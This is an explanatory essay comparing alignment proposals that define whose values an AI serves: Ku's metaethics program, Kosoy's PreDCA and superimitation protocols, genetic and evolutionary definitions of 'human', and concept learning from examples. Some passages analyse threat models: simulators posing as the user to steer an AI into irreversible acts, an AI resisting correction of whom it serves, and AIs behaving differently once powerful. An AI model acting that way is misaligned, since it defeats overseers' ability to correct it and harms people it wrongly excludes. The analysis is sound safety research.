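The program must then determine what Karl's beliefs and preferences are about. In Ku's theory, sensory states refer to their own occurrence, and the brain builds all its other concepts from these by logic and causal reasoning. Karl's concept of his cat might be "whatever causes this purring and this feeling of fur". The program then searches the world model for whatever fits this description.

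One of Lewis's examples shows why an AI needs the world model as well as the brain. Pierre has heard of London, under the name Londres, as a pretty city. With exactly the same brain but different surroundings, he might have heard of Bristol under that name. If Pierre wanted to protect the city, an AI that knew only his brain could not tell which city to protect.

Both theories are internalist, which means Pierre's brain determines the description and the world only supplies what fits it. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed of this type that he knows of. Ku's version has the same weakness as Hibbard's phrase "the variable not observed", because a description can fit nothing in the model or several things.

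### What Karl would value on reflection

The program works out what Karl would value if he made better decisions by his own standards, which are his higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. For example, Karl may dislike his neighbour but also think that he should give up any dislike he cannot justify. Ku doesn't want the AI to act on Karl's present preferences because even the most virtuous people in history turn out, in hindsight, to have had glaring moral flaws.

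Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy. Instead, the program simulates every possible continuation of Karl and combines their preferences. A continuation has more weight if it is more likely, if its decisions satisfy Karl's standards better, and if it is still recognisably Karl. Ku calls this last condition agential identity. It is there because a simulated person must be in some situation or other, and the situation may change them in ways that have nothing to do with their standards. (Simulating people in this much detail also raises Yudkowsky's worry that the simulations might be people themselves.)

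A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how the program could tell distortions from a person's real values, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." The reader added that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. Ku expects this definition to cover biases, noise and mere associations, among other things. Ku also denied that one set of norms applies to all agents, and expected people's standards to overlap without being identical.

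The definition answers the reader's question, at least for people with fairly clear standards. The program would not need a list of biases, and it would keep an unusual taste that Karl endorses. The definition is less helpful if Karl has few views about what he should value, or if his standards conflict. Someone who wants both to keep an open mind and to stay loyal to their parents' beliefs may have no single idealised self for the continuations to approach.

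### Combining different people's values

The last step applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. The program first expresses everyone's preferences in terms of events in the world, so that it can compare them, and then looks for something like their centre of gravity.

Another reader pointed out that the function ranked outcomes from best to worst without giving them numbers, so it did not determine whether a middling outcome was better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. In the example of the robot and the cat, the outcomes had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, so the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the middle outcome is better. If the middle utility were 0.3, the ranking would be the same but the coin toss would be better. Ku agreed and proposed defining people's preferences over lotteries as well as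 outcomes.

The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on the ontology. Suppose a town is choosing between a park, a library and a car park, and the distance between two people is the number of pairs of options they rank in opposite orders.

| | Ranking | Distance from Anna, one kind of car park | Distance from Anna, two kinds of car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | park, library, car park | – | – |
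| Ben | park, car park, library | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | library, park, car park | 1 | 1 |

At first, Ben and Chloe each disagree with Anna about one pair, so they are equally far from her. If the world model then distinguishes a car park with grey tarmac from one with black tarmac, Ben disagrees with Anna about two pairs and Chloe still disagrees about one. Nobody cares about the colour and nobody's values have changed, but Ben is now further from Anna, which could shift the centre of gravity.

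Ku replied that the first version assumes the ontology is given, "perhaps from just an oracle or the world model the AI has inferred". This is a serious limitation for a world-model-first approach, because an AI that learned its own model would choose distinctions that help it predict, and those distinctions could affect how it balances one person's values against another's. One response, from the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, is that an AI should find the values and a suitable ontology together.

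### How far to trust the code

A commenter on *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* welcomed the project but expected it to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute. The commenter gave the example of getting from a brain to its rational self's values, and wondered how many scientific breakthroughs that would take. Ku asked for a specific function that could not be computed, and knew of only Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which a finite approximation could replace. Ku thought everything else should be computable in principle, though perhaps with "super-duper exponentially exponential" computational demands.

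Another commenter compared the program to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run but that serves as a model of ideal intelligence. Ku had made the same comparison in calling the project "AIXI for Friendliness". The comparison is a fair defence against the complaint that the program is impractical. But a computable function can still compute the wrong thing, and the most doubtful part of the program is its definition of a person's rational values.

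Tests of the code cannot settle this. Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, and said these were generally the easier functions and simpler cases, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Ku expected many bugs in the untested parts but thought they would be fairly minor. That may be right about programming errors, which a sympathetic programmer could correct. A philosophical error would be harder to notice because the code would run as its author intended.

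As a partial remedy for philosophical errors, Ku would have the program check whether the human concept of "ought" matches the ethical theory in its code. But this check would rely on the program's own theory of meaning, so a mistake in that theory could also affect it. Ku would add independent checks, such as having the AI show its reasoning and judging its answers to unrelated philosophical problems. Ku also describes the program as a scaffold in which other people could replace any component with a different theory.

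### Where the brains come from

The program's inputs determine what counts as "human". Ku explains that the main function has two parameters, a world *w* and a set of brains *bs*. The world and each brain are separate causal models that somebody supplies, so *bs* has the same role as Hibbard's list *D*. The program goes much further than Hibbard's in specifying what it is for a brain to value something, but someone must decide which brains to include before it runs.

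To find the brains, the program would need another procedure that took *w* and returned *bs*. It might reuse some of its existing parts to divide the world model into candidate systems and look for a decision algorithm in each. This would find many kinds of decision-makers, probably including chimpanzees and perhaps language models and companies. It might also find the same person repeatedly, because Karl's brain without one particular neuron implements almost the same algorithm as the whole brain. Without a rule for drawing one boundary around each person, the program could give Karl billions of votes.

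The procedure would then have to discard every system that is not an adult human. A low-level causal model has no variable labelled "adult" or "human", so the designers would need to specify which patterns of variables count as each. Ku's abstract mentions adult human brains only as a simplifying assumption, and it would be unfair to read this as a considered judgement about anyone else. But if someone used the program as it stands, that assumption would determine the results of several of the test cases.

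A newborn is human but not adult, so its brain is not in *bs*, and it depends on the concern of the adults whose brains are in it. Adding the newborn's brain would not help much, because it presumably has no higher-order standards, and almost every change in its values as it grows up would come from its development and its parents. Those changes are distortions by Ku's definition. Lewis also allows exceptions to his claim that every human being has a system of beliefs and desires that fits his principles, but he doesn't say whether newborns are exceptions.

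An adult with severe dementia qualifies under both words, but it is unclear what the program would find. It would start from the brain as it is now, and agential identity would favour continuations that stay close to that state. Wishes the person held for sixty years would count only if the present brain still contained them in some form. Designers who wanted to respect those wishes could instead supply a model of the brain from ten years earlier, since the program would accept either model.

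Whole-brain emulations are the hardest case to classify. Ku says they would probably work as inputs in place of causal models of brains, so the program could read an emulation's values without being changed. Whether an emulation counts as an "adult human brain" depends on whether the phrase refers to biology or behaviour. If the designers include emulations, they also have to decide how to count copies. A mathematical set contains each element only once, so two identical models of Karl would presumably count as one until they differed in any state.

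## Kosoy's proposal to find the human by causal role

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed in 2022 that the AI should find the relevant human itself by looking for whoever brought it into existence, rather than relying on designers to list the humans, as in Hibbard's proposal, or supply the brains, as in Ku's. In principle, the AI could check this description without knowing any biology, much as Hibbard's agent could check which variable its sensors did not show. Kosoy named the protocol PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI detects the agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them it should serve, and then pursues what those agents value. Kosoy called this the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, but it remains an informal sketch, and much of the mathematics it relies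 on is conjectural.

### Which programs the universe is running

An AI can find a person by their role in the AI's own history only if its world model contains both the person and the AI. Hibbard's ρ(*o* | *ha*) predicts what the agent will observe, so it describes everything from the agent's point of view. Kosoy thinks this distorts the agent's reasoning. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black. In terms of pixels, this hypothesis is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that physics stays the same, but in terms of particles it is extremely complicated, because a camera under a towel is nothing special in physics.

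*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) introduces a framework that describes the universe from outside, with the AI as one of its parts. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and what programs output, so the AI can use it to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if something physical would have to be different for the program to give a different output.

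*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) applies this test to 7 × 9. If the physical history of a universe is compatible with the answer being 16 and also with its being 42, then nothing in that universe depends on the answer. Nobody has worked it out on a working calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine. If the history is compatible only with 63, the universe has run the computation. The AI locates itself in the same way, by searching for places where its own source code is running. It expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

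An "infra-Bayesian" agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each plan by its worst result across the set. Kosoy needs this because an agent with ordinary probabilities would conclude that nearly every program is always running. It could not consider what would be different if 7 × 9 came to something else.

In this framework, people are also programs that run on brains. Kosoy would count any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human as an uploaded human, so both a brain and an emulation of it qualify.

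Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA, objected that the test detects information about a program's output, which can exist without the program running. He imagined a program that searches for a structure satisfying the axioms of a mathematical theory, which would show that the theory is consistent. A second program simulates a room in which a computer searches the same theory for a contradiction and gives a person an electric shock if it finds one, then outputs whether the person screamed. Only one of the two searches can succeed, so a universe that runs only the first program also determines whether the person would scream. Soto asked whether the AI would conclude that somebody was in the room. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, such as everything else the person does while waiting, and that running only the first program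 would determine none of their results. Soto accepted this. The reply is convincing for a person simulated in full detail, but it is less clear what the AI should conclude if the universe contains only some of those computations.

### How the AI recognises an agent

The universe presumably runs a great many programs that nobody would want an AI to serve, so PreDCA needs a test for agency. A program is an agent to the extent that it is good at pursuing some reasonably simple goal. For a program *G* and a candidate utility function *U*, Kosoy defines

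*g*(*G* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well on *U* as *G* does)

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. If only one random policy in eight does as well as the program, *g* is 3. The program's score on *U* is *g* minus *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. The score includes this penalty because any object perfectly achieves some goal. A table, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly that table, but that goal takes a very long description.

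The same score tells the AI which utility function the program probably has. Suppose the AI is considering two functions for Maria. One says that the children are fed and the cat is safe, and the other says only that she keeps busy. (Real descriptions would be far longer than these.)

| | Length of the function | Random policies that do as well as Maria | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children fed and cat safe | 20 bits | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | 10 |
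| Keeps busy | 5 bits | 1 in 2⁵ | 5 | 0 |

A function's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its score, so the AI favours the first function by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The first function is longer, but explaining more of what Maria does raises its score by much more than the extra length lowers it.

The result depends heavily on how a random policy is defined, as one reader pointed out. Suppose Maria makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices, and a program that reproduces all of them takes 1,000 bits. A copycat function, which gives 1 for acting exactly as Maria does and 0 for anything else, also takes about 1,000 bits. If a random policy tosses a coin at every choice, only one in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ matches her, so the copycat function scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. A 100-bit function that rewards feeding the children would score only 3,000 − 100 = 2,900, even if just one policy in 2³⁰⁰⁰ did as well as Maria.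 The AI would then conclude that Maria's only aim is to act exactly as she does.

One way to avoid this problem is to draw random policies by picking random programs, with shorter programs more likely. A 1,000-bit program then turns up at least about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, so the copycat function can't score much above zero. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a new agency measure that also uses program length, and the copycat function typically gains nothing under it. She also conjectured that an ideally rational agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

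Maria is not ideally rational, and some critics say that people have no utility functions at all. Kosoy compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass. No one can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use its centre of mass without difficulty. She adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have fairly definite values. This is a reasonable defence of using a utility function as an approximation, but the sun's vague edge hardly moves its centre of mass, and nobody has shown that human inconsistency makes as little difference to what an AI would do.

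Kosoy also recognises that an AI could presumably infer a utility function exactly only from someone who pursued it perfectly, and such a person would need no help. The AI must therefore do better than Maria while working from an inexact estimate of her utility function. Kosoy hopes it can do this by running more computations than she can. If the estimate is poor, the errors could outweigh this advantage.

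### Cats, aliens and other precursors

The first of PreDCA's three steps is to find the AI's precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's source code from ever running. The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor because she could have chosen not to press it. But the definition may also include her cat, which could have bitten through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded Earth long ago. Nearly everyone who has ever lived may also qualify, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

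The definition can also miss the most obvious precursor, the engineer who starts the AI. If a hypothesis already implies that she starts it, supposing otherwise produces a contradiction instead of an alternative history. Kosoy suggests applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave open whether the AI comes to exist. She lists possible flaws in this definition among her main concerns.

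The second step, classification, requires the AI to tell humans from other precursors. In Kosoy's first outline, the AI sorts precursors into three classes. Humans are benign, and the AI serves them. Animals and earlier AI systems are irrelevant, so the AI ignores the values of the chimpanzee and the language model among the test cases. Anything else is malign, and the AI rejects any hypothesis that contains it, for reasons related to simulations. Causal role can't separate these classes, because the engineer and her cat both pass the test for a precursor. Kosoy proposed to use the agency score, the computing resources each agent seems to have, and a very rough model of humans from neuroscience. She admitted that she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science.

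In the third step, assistance, the AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result. It uses the values they held before it existed so that it gains nothing by changing people. Hibbard fixes a date for his raters for the same reason.

### The nearest agent

Kosoy then suggested a way to pick out the user without classifying everyone. The AI looks for the agent with which it exchanges information most quickly and closely. For example, Maria might read a word a fifth of a second after the AI prints it, and the AI's camera might capture her frown within a second. The same exchange would take hours with a manager who reads the transcript after lunch, and at least two centuries with aliens a hundred light years away. The AI would measure these links by supposing that one agent acts at random and calculating how much the other's observations would reveal about those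 actions.

The user must still be a precursor. Otherwise the AI could create a new agent, place it closer than Maria and serve that agent instead. This requirement also excludes the person born in 2150, because a precursor's existence cannot depend on what the AI does.

By 2023, Kosoy had made this the centre of the protocol and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation (later Computational Superimitation). The AI starts in a room with the user. It watches through a camera, and the user can see everything it prints. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out the user among them, and infers what the user values. It discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, scoring outcomes under each one by the values of that hypothesis's user.

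This version no longer needs a definition of "human", because the user doesn't have to be human. A chimpanzee that had learned to use a touch screen could presumably qualify if it were alone with the machine. The designers still choose whose values count, but by deciding who goes into the room instead of writing a list. They would have to admit only one user, because if two engineers sat at the terminal, the true hypothesis would contain two users and the AI would reject it, leaving only false ones. An attentive cat might have the same effect if it scored highly enough as an agent.

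### Simulators who pose as the user

The rule about discarding hypotheses guards against an attack that Kosoy and Appel describe with two imaginary agents. Kappa is a superintelligent AI on Earth, and Mu is a superintelligent agent in another, purely hypothetical universe. Mu wants to influence Earth, so it runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't tell at first whether it is on Earth or in one of these simulations. If Kappa models the world from its own point of view, the simulation may be the simpler hypothesis, because Mu can feed Kappa observations directly, while an account based on physics also has to specify where in the universe Kappa's camera is. Once Kappa is convinced it is in a simulation, it expects the simulation to depart from Earth's history at a moment Mu chooses, and it may do something irreversible that benefits Mu. This can happen even if Mu doesn't exist,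 as long as Kappa believes it does.

According to Kosoy and Appel, physicalism makes the attack less dangerous but does not prevent it. A description from outside does not need to specify the camera's location, so the simulation loses its overwhelming advantage. But PreDCA gives a simulator a second way to attack, because the simulator is also a precursor in a simulated world, and the AI might mistake it for the user.

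Soto argued that a simulator could slow the simulation down and read the AI's output before the simulated Maria does. The simulator could also make microscopic changes that the AI would notice. The simulator's loop with the AI would then be tighter than Maria's.

Kosoy replied that the AI would count every agent whose loop is shorter than some threshold as a user, rather than choosing only the agent with the tightest loop, and would discard any hypothesis with two users. Soto then suggested that the simulator might lengthen Maria's loop past the threshold, leaving itself as the only user. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, or the AI's observations will refute it, so it has to compute Maria's responses to the AI and the AI's responses to her. Soto thought a simulator could still add small delays where the AI wasn't yet sure of the physical details,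 but Kosoy pointed out that a small delay would leave Maria inside the threshold.

She then raised a harder case herself, in which the simulation contains only a rough sketch of Maria, convincing on camera but not detailed enough to register as an agent.

| Hypothesis | Agents inside the threshold | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reality | Maria | Serves Maria |
| Detailed simulation, simulator close | Maria and the simulator | Discards the hypothesis |
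| Detailed simulation, simulator far away | Maria | Serves Maria |
| Rough simulation, simulator close | The simulator | Serves the simulator |

Only the last row is a disaster. Kosoy suggested that the protocol might have to accept roughly simulated agents as possible users. Alternatively, any simulation good enough to fool the AI might turn out to be an agent with values similar to Maria's, in which case there would be no problem to fix. She thought that deciding between these possibilities would probably require working out more of the mathematics.

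Soto worried more broadly that the AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and that no procedure designed by people could remove every bad one. He had also doubted that a model of human cognition would help, because simulators could resemble humans as closely as they needed to. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model necessary. On the size of the search, she observed that some cryptographic protocols resist every attack in a vast space, provided their assumptions hold. Soto conceded that this comparison shows his argument from variety is not decisive. But Kosoy does not yet have a proof like those in cryptography. She conjectures that if Maria and the AI share a universe, see much the same things and start from similar beliefs, they will end up with similar beliefs. Any simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI would then be one that Maria should accept too. Kosoy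 notes that the theorem might also require them to have similar utility functions from the start, which could make the argument circular.

A mistake at this stage would be hard to correct. Once the AI is confident that it has found its user, it will defer to people only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires, which Kosoy lists as one of the protocol's weaknesses.

### Worlds worse than nothing

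The original mathematics also restricted what an agent could value. Under what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, it must consider having both at least as good as having either one, and having neither the worst outcome. More generally, the destruction of everything is always the worst possibility, and adding a separate world can never make things worse.

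Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it did not exist. An AI that obeyed the principle could not represent this preference. Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical harm might be small, because an AI would seldom have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. They also describe a less remote danger, in which an AI looking for a compromise between two users, Alice and Bob, creates a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against a version of Bob, and the AI would count these against the plan less heavily than Bob would.

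The principle comes from how the framework handles uncertainty. Whatever the evidence, the original method leaves open the possibility that the universe is running every computation. The agent judges each plan by its worst case, so it has to assume that any computation it counts as bad will run under every plan, and the badness makes no difference to its choices. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts instead from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, which lets an agent prefer that a computation never run.

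Kosoy has since said that the monotonicity problem seems to have a satisfactory solution. In 2021, she and Appel considered a similar solution but expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn. The newer paper proves that its method always gives a consistent account of which computations are running, but this is a weaker result than showing that an agent can learn well with it.

### Everyone who is not the user

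In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader". This leaves much of the question of whose values an AI should learn unanswered. The protocol lets the AI identify which agent in the universe is Maria, but gives no reason why it should serve her rather than someone else. A company would probably put an employee in the room, and the AI would infer that employee's own values, not the company's policy or the public's wishes.

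A refinement of the protocol adds bargaining between the possible users under different hypotheses about the universe. Maria as she would be in one universe bargains with whoever the user would be in another, and her neighbours take no part. The formal standard that Kosoy hopes to meet is also limited to the user. Under it, an AI is aligned when it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. A proof that the AI met this standard would reassure Maria, but whether it should reassure her neighbours would depend on what she wants for them.

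If Maria is the user, the outcomes in most of the test cases depend on her values. The newborn, the woman with dementia and the person born in 2150 do well if she cares about them. If the AI served several users, the outcomes would still depend on those users' values, and the AI would need weights to combine them.

The original version combines the utility functions of all the human precursors, so it is much more inclusive. It counts the cryonics patient, who could have interfered with the AI's creation while alive. But it also counts the prehistoric dead, and Kosoy doesn't necessarily want an AI to act for them. They satisfy the causal test just as everyone alive today does, so the designers would have to add a separate rule to exclude them.

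Soto expected that a user's values would normally include leaving important decisions to future people. He still worried that the AI would take too much from one person's messy habits and one civilisation's quirks, permanently marking the future. Kosoy did not think this kind of lock-in was a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that what matters to her is satisfying her present preferences, which may already include humanity's long-term flourishing, and she didn't dispute this. The AI will act on such preferences if Maria has them, but nothing else in the protocol requires it to consider future people.

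## Defining "human" in advance by lists, biology or examples

Kosoy's later protocol can do without a definition of "human" because the designers decide who sits in the room with the AI. A system meant to serve everyone needs another way to establish who "everyone" is. Supporters of the definition-first approach would establish this before the system starts, mainly because a mistake about who counts could be permanent. As one contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) argues, whatever an extremely powerful agent wants will probably happen. The AI would also have trouble noticing such a mistake. It would eventually correct a false belief about people's diets because its predictions would fail, but if it wrongly left people with severe dementia out of the class it served, all its predictions could still come true. It might even resist correction, because by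 its own standards a version of itself that served more people would do worse.

Testing the AI first would not reliably catch the mistake. *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes a "King Lear problem", in which it is hard to know how someone will behave with power over you if you have only seen them without it. The name comes from Shakespeare's king, who hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, who then turn on him.

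Designers can also read a definition, publish it and argue about it, which they cannot do with a vast learned model. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels across it. Scientists see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object is travelling from A to B and train a model to predict the readings. The model may predict them well, but the scientists don't know what a glider is made of, so they don't know what to look for inside the model.

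However, a computer may not be able to use a definition that people can read. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and that defining it by other high-level human concepts isn't enough. Similarly, a computer cannot apply a definition of "human" as "a member of the species *Homo sapiens*" until somebody has spelled out what a member and a species are, and the full definition might be almost as hard to check as a learned model.

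A list of names, such as Hibbard's list *D*, is the easiest definition to inspect, but the AI still has to recognise the same people next year, and the list does not cover anyone born later. A general definition is meant to solve both problems.

### Genes and descent

In an online discussion with the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, a reader proposed a biological definition. It counts everyone who is genetically human on a certain date, plus all their descendants from "the naturally occurring process", with constraints on each life from conception onwards to rule out manipulation. The reader also offered a simpler version that counts only those who are genetically human on that date. Armstrong thought the first version would be very hard to write and the second easier but still a challenge, and he gave several awkward cases.

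One is a molar pregnancy, in which a fertilised egg grows into a mass of abnormal tissue instead of a baby. The tissue is genetically human, so it satisfies the first clause. The designers could exclude it by requiring a brain. But an early embryo has no brain either, so a rule added to handle a rare medical condition would also decide whether early embryos count as human, which people dispute bitterly.

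An AI that counted one person per genome would miscount identical twins and chimeras. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share almost all their DNA, so the pair would get a single vote in Hibbard's average. A chimera, a person whose body contains cells from two fertilised eggs, usually because two embryos fused early in pregnancy, would get two votes. Counting bodies corrects both errors but may treat conjoined twins as one person. Counting brains also counts conjoined twins correctly, but then the AI is no longer using genes to count people.

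The simpler version also requires the AI to match each person to the "same" person at a later date. Matching by genome could pick out Maria's shed skin cells or her amputated leg, which carry her genome but are not Maria. The AI could instead track whichever part contains her brain, but its designers would then need a rule for which physical changes a person can undergo and still be the same person. Transplants also make it unclear what counts as "genetically human". If surgeons replaced all of a monkey's organs except its brain with human ones, a test that sampled most of its organs would classify it as human.

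The first version does not count a clone born after the start date as human, because the clone did not come from the natural process. Under the second, an AI that recognised people by their genomes might mistake the clone for the person whose cell they came from. The "natural process" clause would arguably also exclude children conceived by IVF after the start date. The designers could list permitted methods of reproduction, but they would have to foresee methods that nobody has invented, and a loose list would let an AI manufacture people who were easy to please. The constraints on manipulation are meant to prevent this, but Armstrong doubted that anyone could write them, because future humans or AIs may be capable of manipulations that people today cannot anticipate.

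Even ordinary descent has no obvious end. *Intergenerational couplings in the family* traces a living person's ancestors back through tens of thousands of generations. Experts would agree that the person's parents were *Homo sapiens* and that the most distant ancestors were something else, perhaps *Homo heidelbergensis*, but no parent and child in the line would differ sharply. Descendants could change just as much and still count as human under a definition based on descent.

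Several of these repairs look for a brain, which suggests that the genome was only a convenient sign of something else. Armstrong calls such a method a crude measure, meaning one that relies on features of the world that its designers have not specified. His example in *Crude measures* is politicians who knew no nuclear physics but got an atomic bomb by giving scientists money and administrators. The same policy would have failed twenty years earlier. Similarly, "genetically human" works fairly well today because almost every living body with a human genome belongs to exactly one person, but a powerful AI could change that.

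Crude measures mainly fail when something optimises them. An AI maximising average satisfaction across the class of humans would have a reason to find unusual ways of adding members to that class. As a partial remedy, Armstrong suggests ranking many candidate utility functions by the score an AI with each one would be expected to achieve on the crude measure, then choosing one just above an acceptable threshold instead of the highest. He would also combine several measures. These steps might discourage the AI from exploiting loopholes, but no threshold can determine whether an emulation is human.

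### Values that evolved

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines "human values" as the evolutionary adaptations that shape which outcomes humans, as social animals, prefer. These include a liking for flowers and for temperatures around 75°F, as well as a sense of fairness. They rank only some outcomes, so many utility functions are compatible with them. For example, almost everyone's intuitions rule out killing all humans, but societies reach different conclusions about individual rights and group cohesion.

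The sense of fairness also determines whose well-being an AI should look after. Social animals apply fairness to members of their group, and in a society that trades globally, the group is the entire human species and, to some extent, its dogs and cats. AI systems are excluded because people build them, which makes them tools in evolutionary terms, like a beaver's dam. An evolved being will look after its own interests, so people can ally with it but cannot simply design it to want what they want, as they can with an AI, at least in principle. Under the proposal, giving moral weight to an AI is therefore a category error, and an extinction risk if the AI is very capable. Emulations are included because evolution shaped the brains they copy, and silicon creatures would also be included if they had really evolved.

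This deals with emulations better than a test of genes does. But if engineers trained a network from scratch until it behaved exactly like an emulation of Karl, with the same stated wishes and the same choices, the definition would seem to include the emulation and exclude the network. The argument for excluding the network is that doing so is in humanity's interest. The proposal openly presents this as practical advice, not as a moral claim, so it leaves open whether anyone could wrong the network.

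One critic in the comments objected that human values conflict with each other and include a drive for dominance, so copying them into an AI would not make it safe. The proposal's author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, but agreed that starting with an AI that imitates human drives is challenging. The author had not decided what to do if 2–4% of people had different genes for the relevant values.

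The same critic pointed out that people evolved to favour their own tribe, while concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development". The author answered that intelligent people in a world of nuclear-armed alliances should treat the species and its pets as their tribe. The critic responded that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. The critic has the stronger argument, at least about what the theory implies. Evolutionary psychology is supposed to describe what people value, but the author's answer is about what they would be wise to value. The decision to include everyone seems to come from the author's good sense rather than from the evolutionary definition.

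Another reader thought the proposal was a continuation of CEV rather than an alternative to it. The author largely conceded this, because some evolved values suit present conditions badly. People who love sugar and fat may also want not to die of heart disease, and the AI would have to work out what they would want if they knew more. The author also describes much of current evolutionary psychology as plausible stories that nobody has tested properly, so the AI would have to nearly complete that science before it knew what the definition referred to. The designers would write one phrase in advance, and the AI would get nearly everything else from its world model.

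### Examples and the concepts that fit them

Designers who cannot define "human" might show the AI examples instead. Hibbard proposed something like this for happiness in 2001. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the more intelligent machines were doing.

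Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answers that this confuses two abilities. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smile from a molecular smiley face, because the data are different. Whether both belong in the category that the designers wanted is another matter. In his example, the AI learns from labelled pictures and later meets new things, including the molecular faces. Two of the concepts it might have learned compare as follows:

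| Item | Label in training | Narrow concept | Wide concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No | No |
| A new human smile | – | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face | – | No | Yes |
| A galaxy | – | No | No |

The training labels fit both concepts perfectly, so more examples of the same kinds would not separate them. Intelligence alone would not either, because the AI's concept fits everything it was given and it isn't making a factual error.

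An enormous number of concepts can fit the same labelled examples. With three pixels, each black or white, there are 2³ = 8 possible pictures. A concept puts each picture in or out of the category, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. If the designers label five of the pictures, three remain, and 2³ = 8 concepts still fit. Every picture they leave unlabelled doubles the number. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and no designer could label more than a tiny fraction of them. A learner can choose between the remaining concepts only because it favours some over others before it sees any data. This preference is called its inductive bias.

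Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified all 100 photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of training pictures that show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them, which a system could sort by either the smile or the word.

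Better photographs would deal with the clouds and the writing, but Yudkowsky's case of Terri Schiavo, the woman in a vegetative state, is more difficult. Suppose an AI learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the people who labelled the pictures never had to consider what matters when a body breathes but most of the brain has gone, and the AI can't learn that from their labels. Examples of present-day humans likewise wouldn't teach it how to classify emulations. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best".

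These arguments count every possible concept, but real learners strongly favour some of them. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that about ten central examples are enough to pick out a concept that the learner already has. Edge cases would remain, as they do for people, and the commenter doubts that any complete definition avoids them. This is a good reply to the arithmetic, because people learn what a doorknob is from far fewer than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ examples. But it helps only if the AI's concepts resemble human ones, and people are bad at noticing where they don't. As a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories* observes, nobody thinks about radiant heat when telling cats from rocks, so designers would not think to check whether a classifier was relying on it. Another participant expected that, long before anyone built an all-powerful AI, developers would need a lesser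 one that could work out what people meant.

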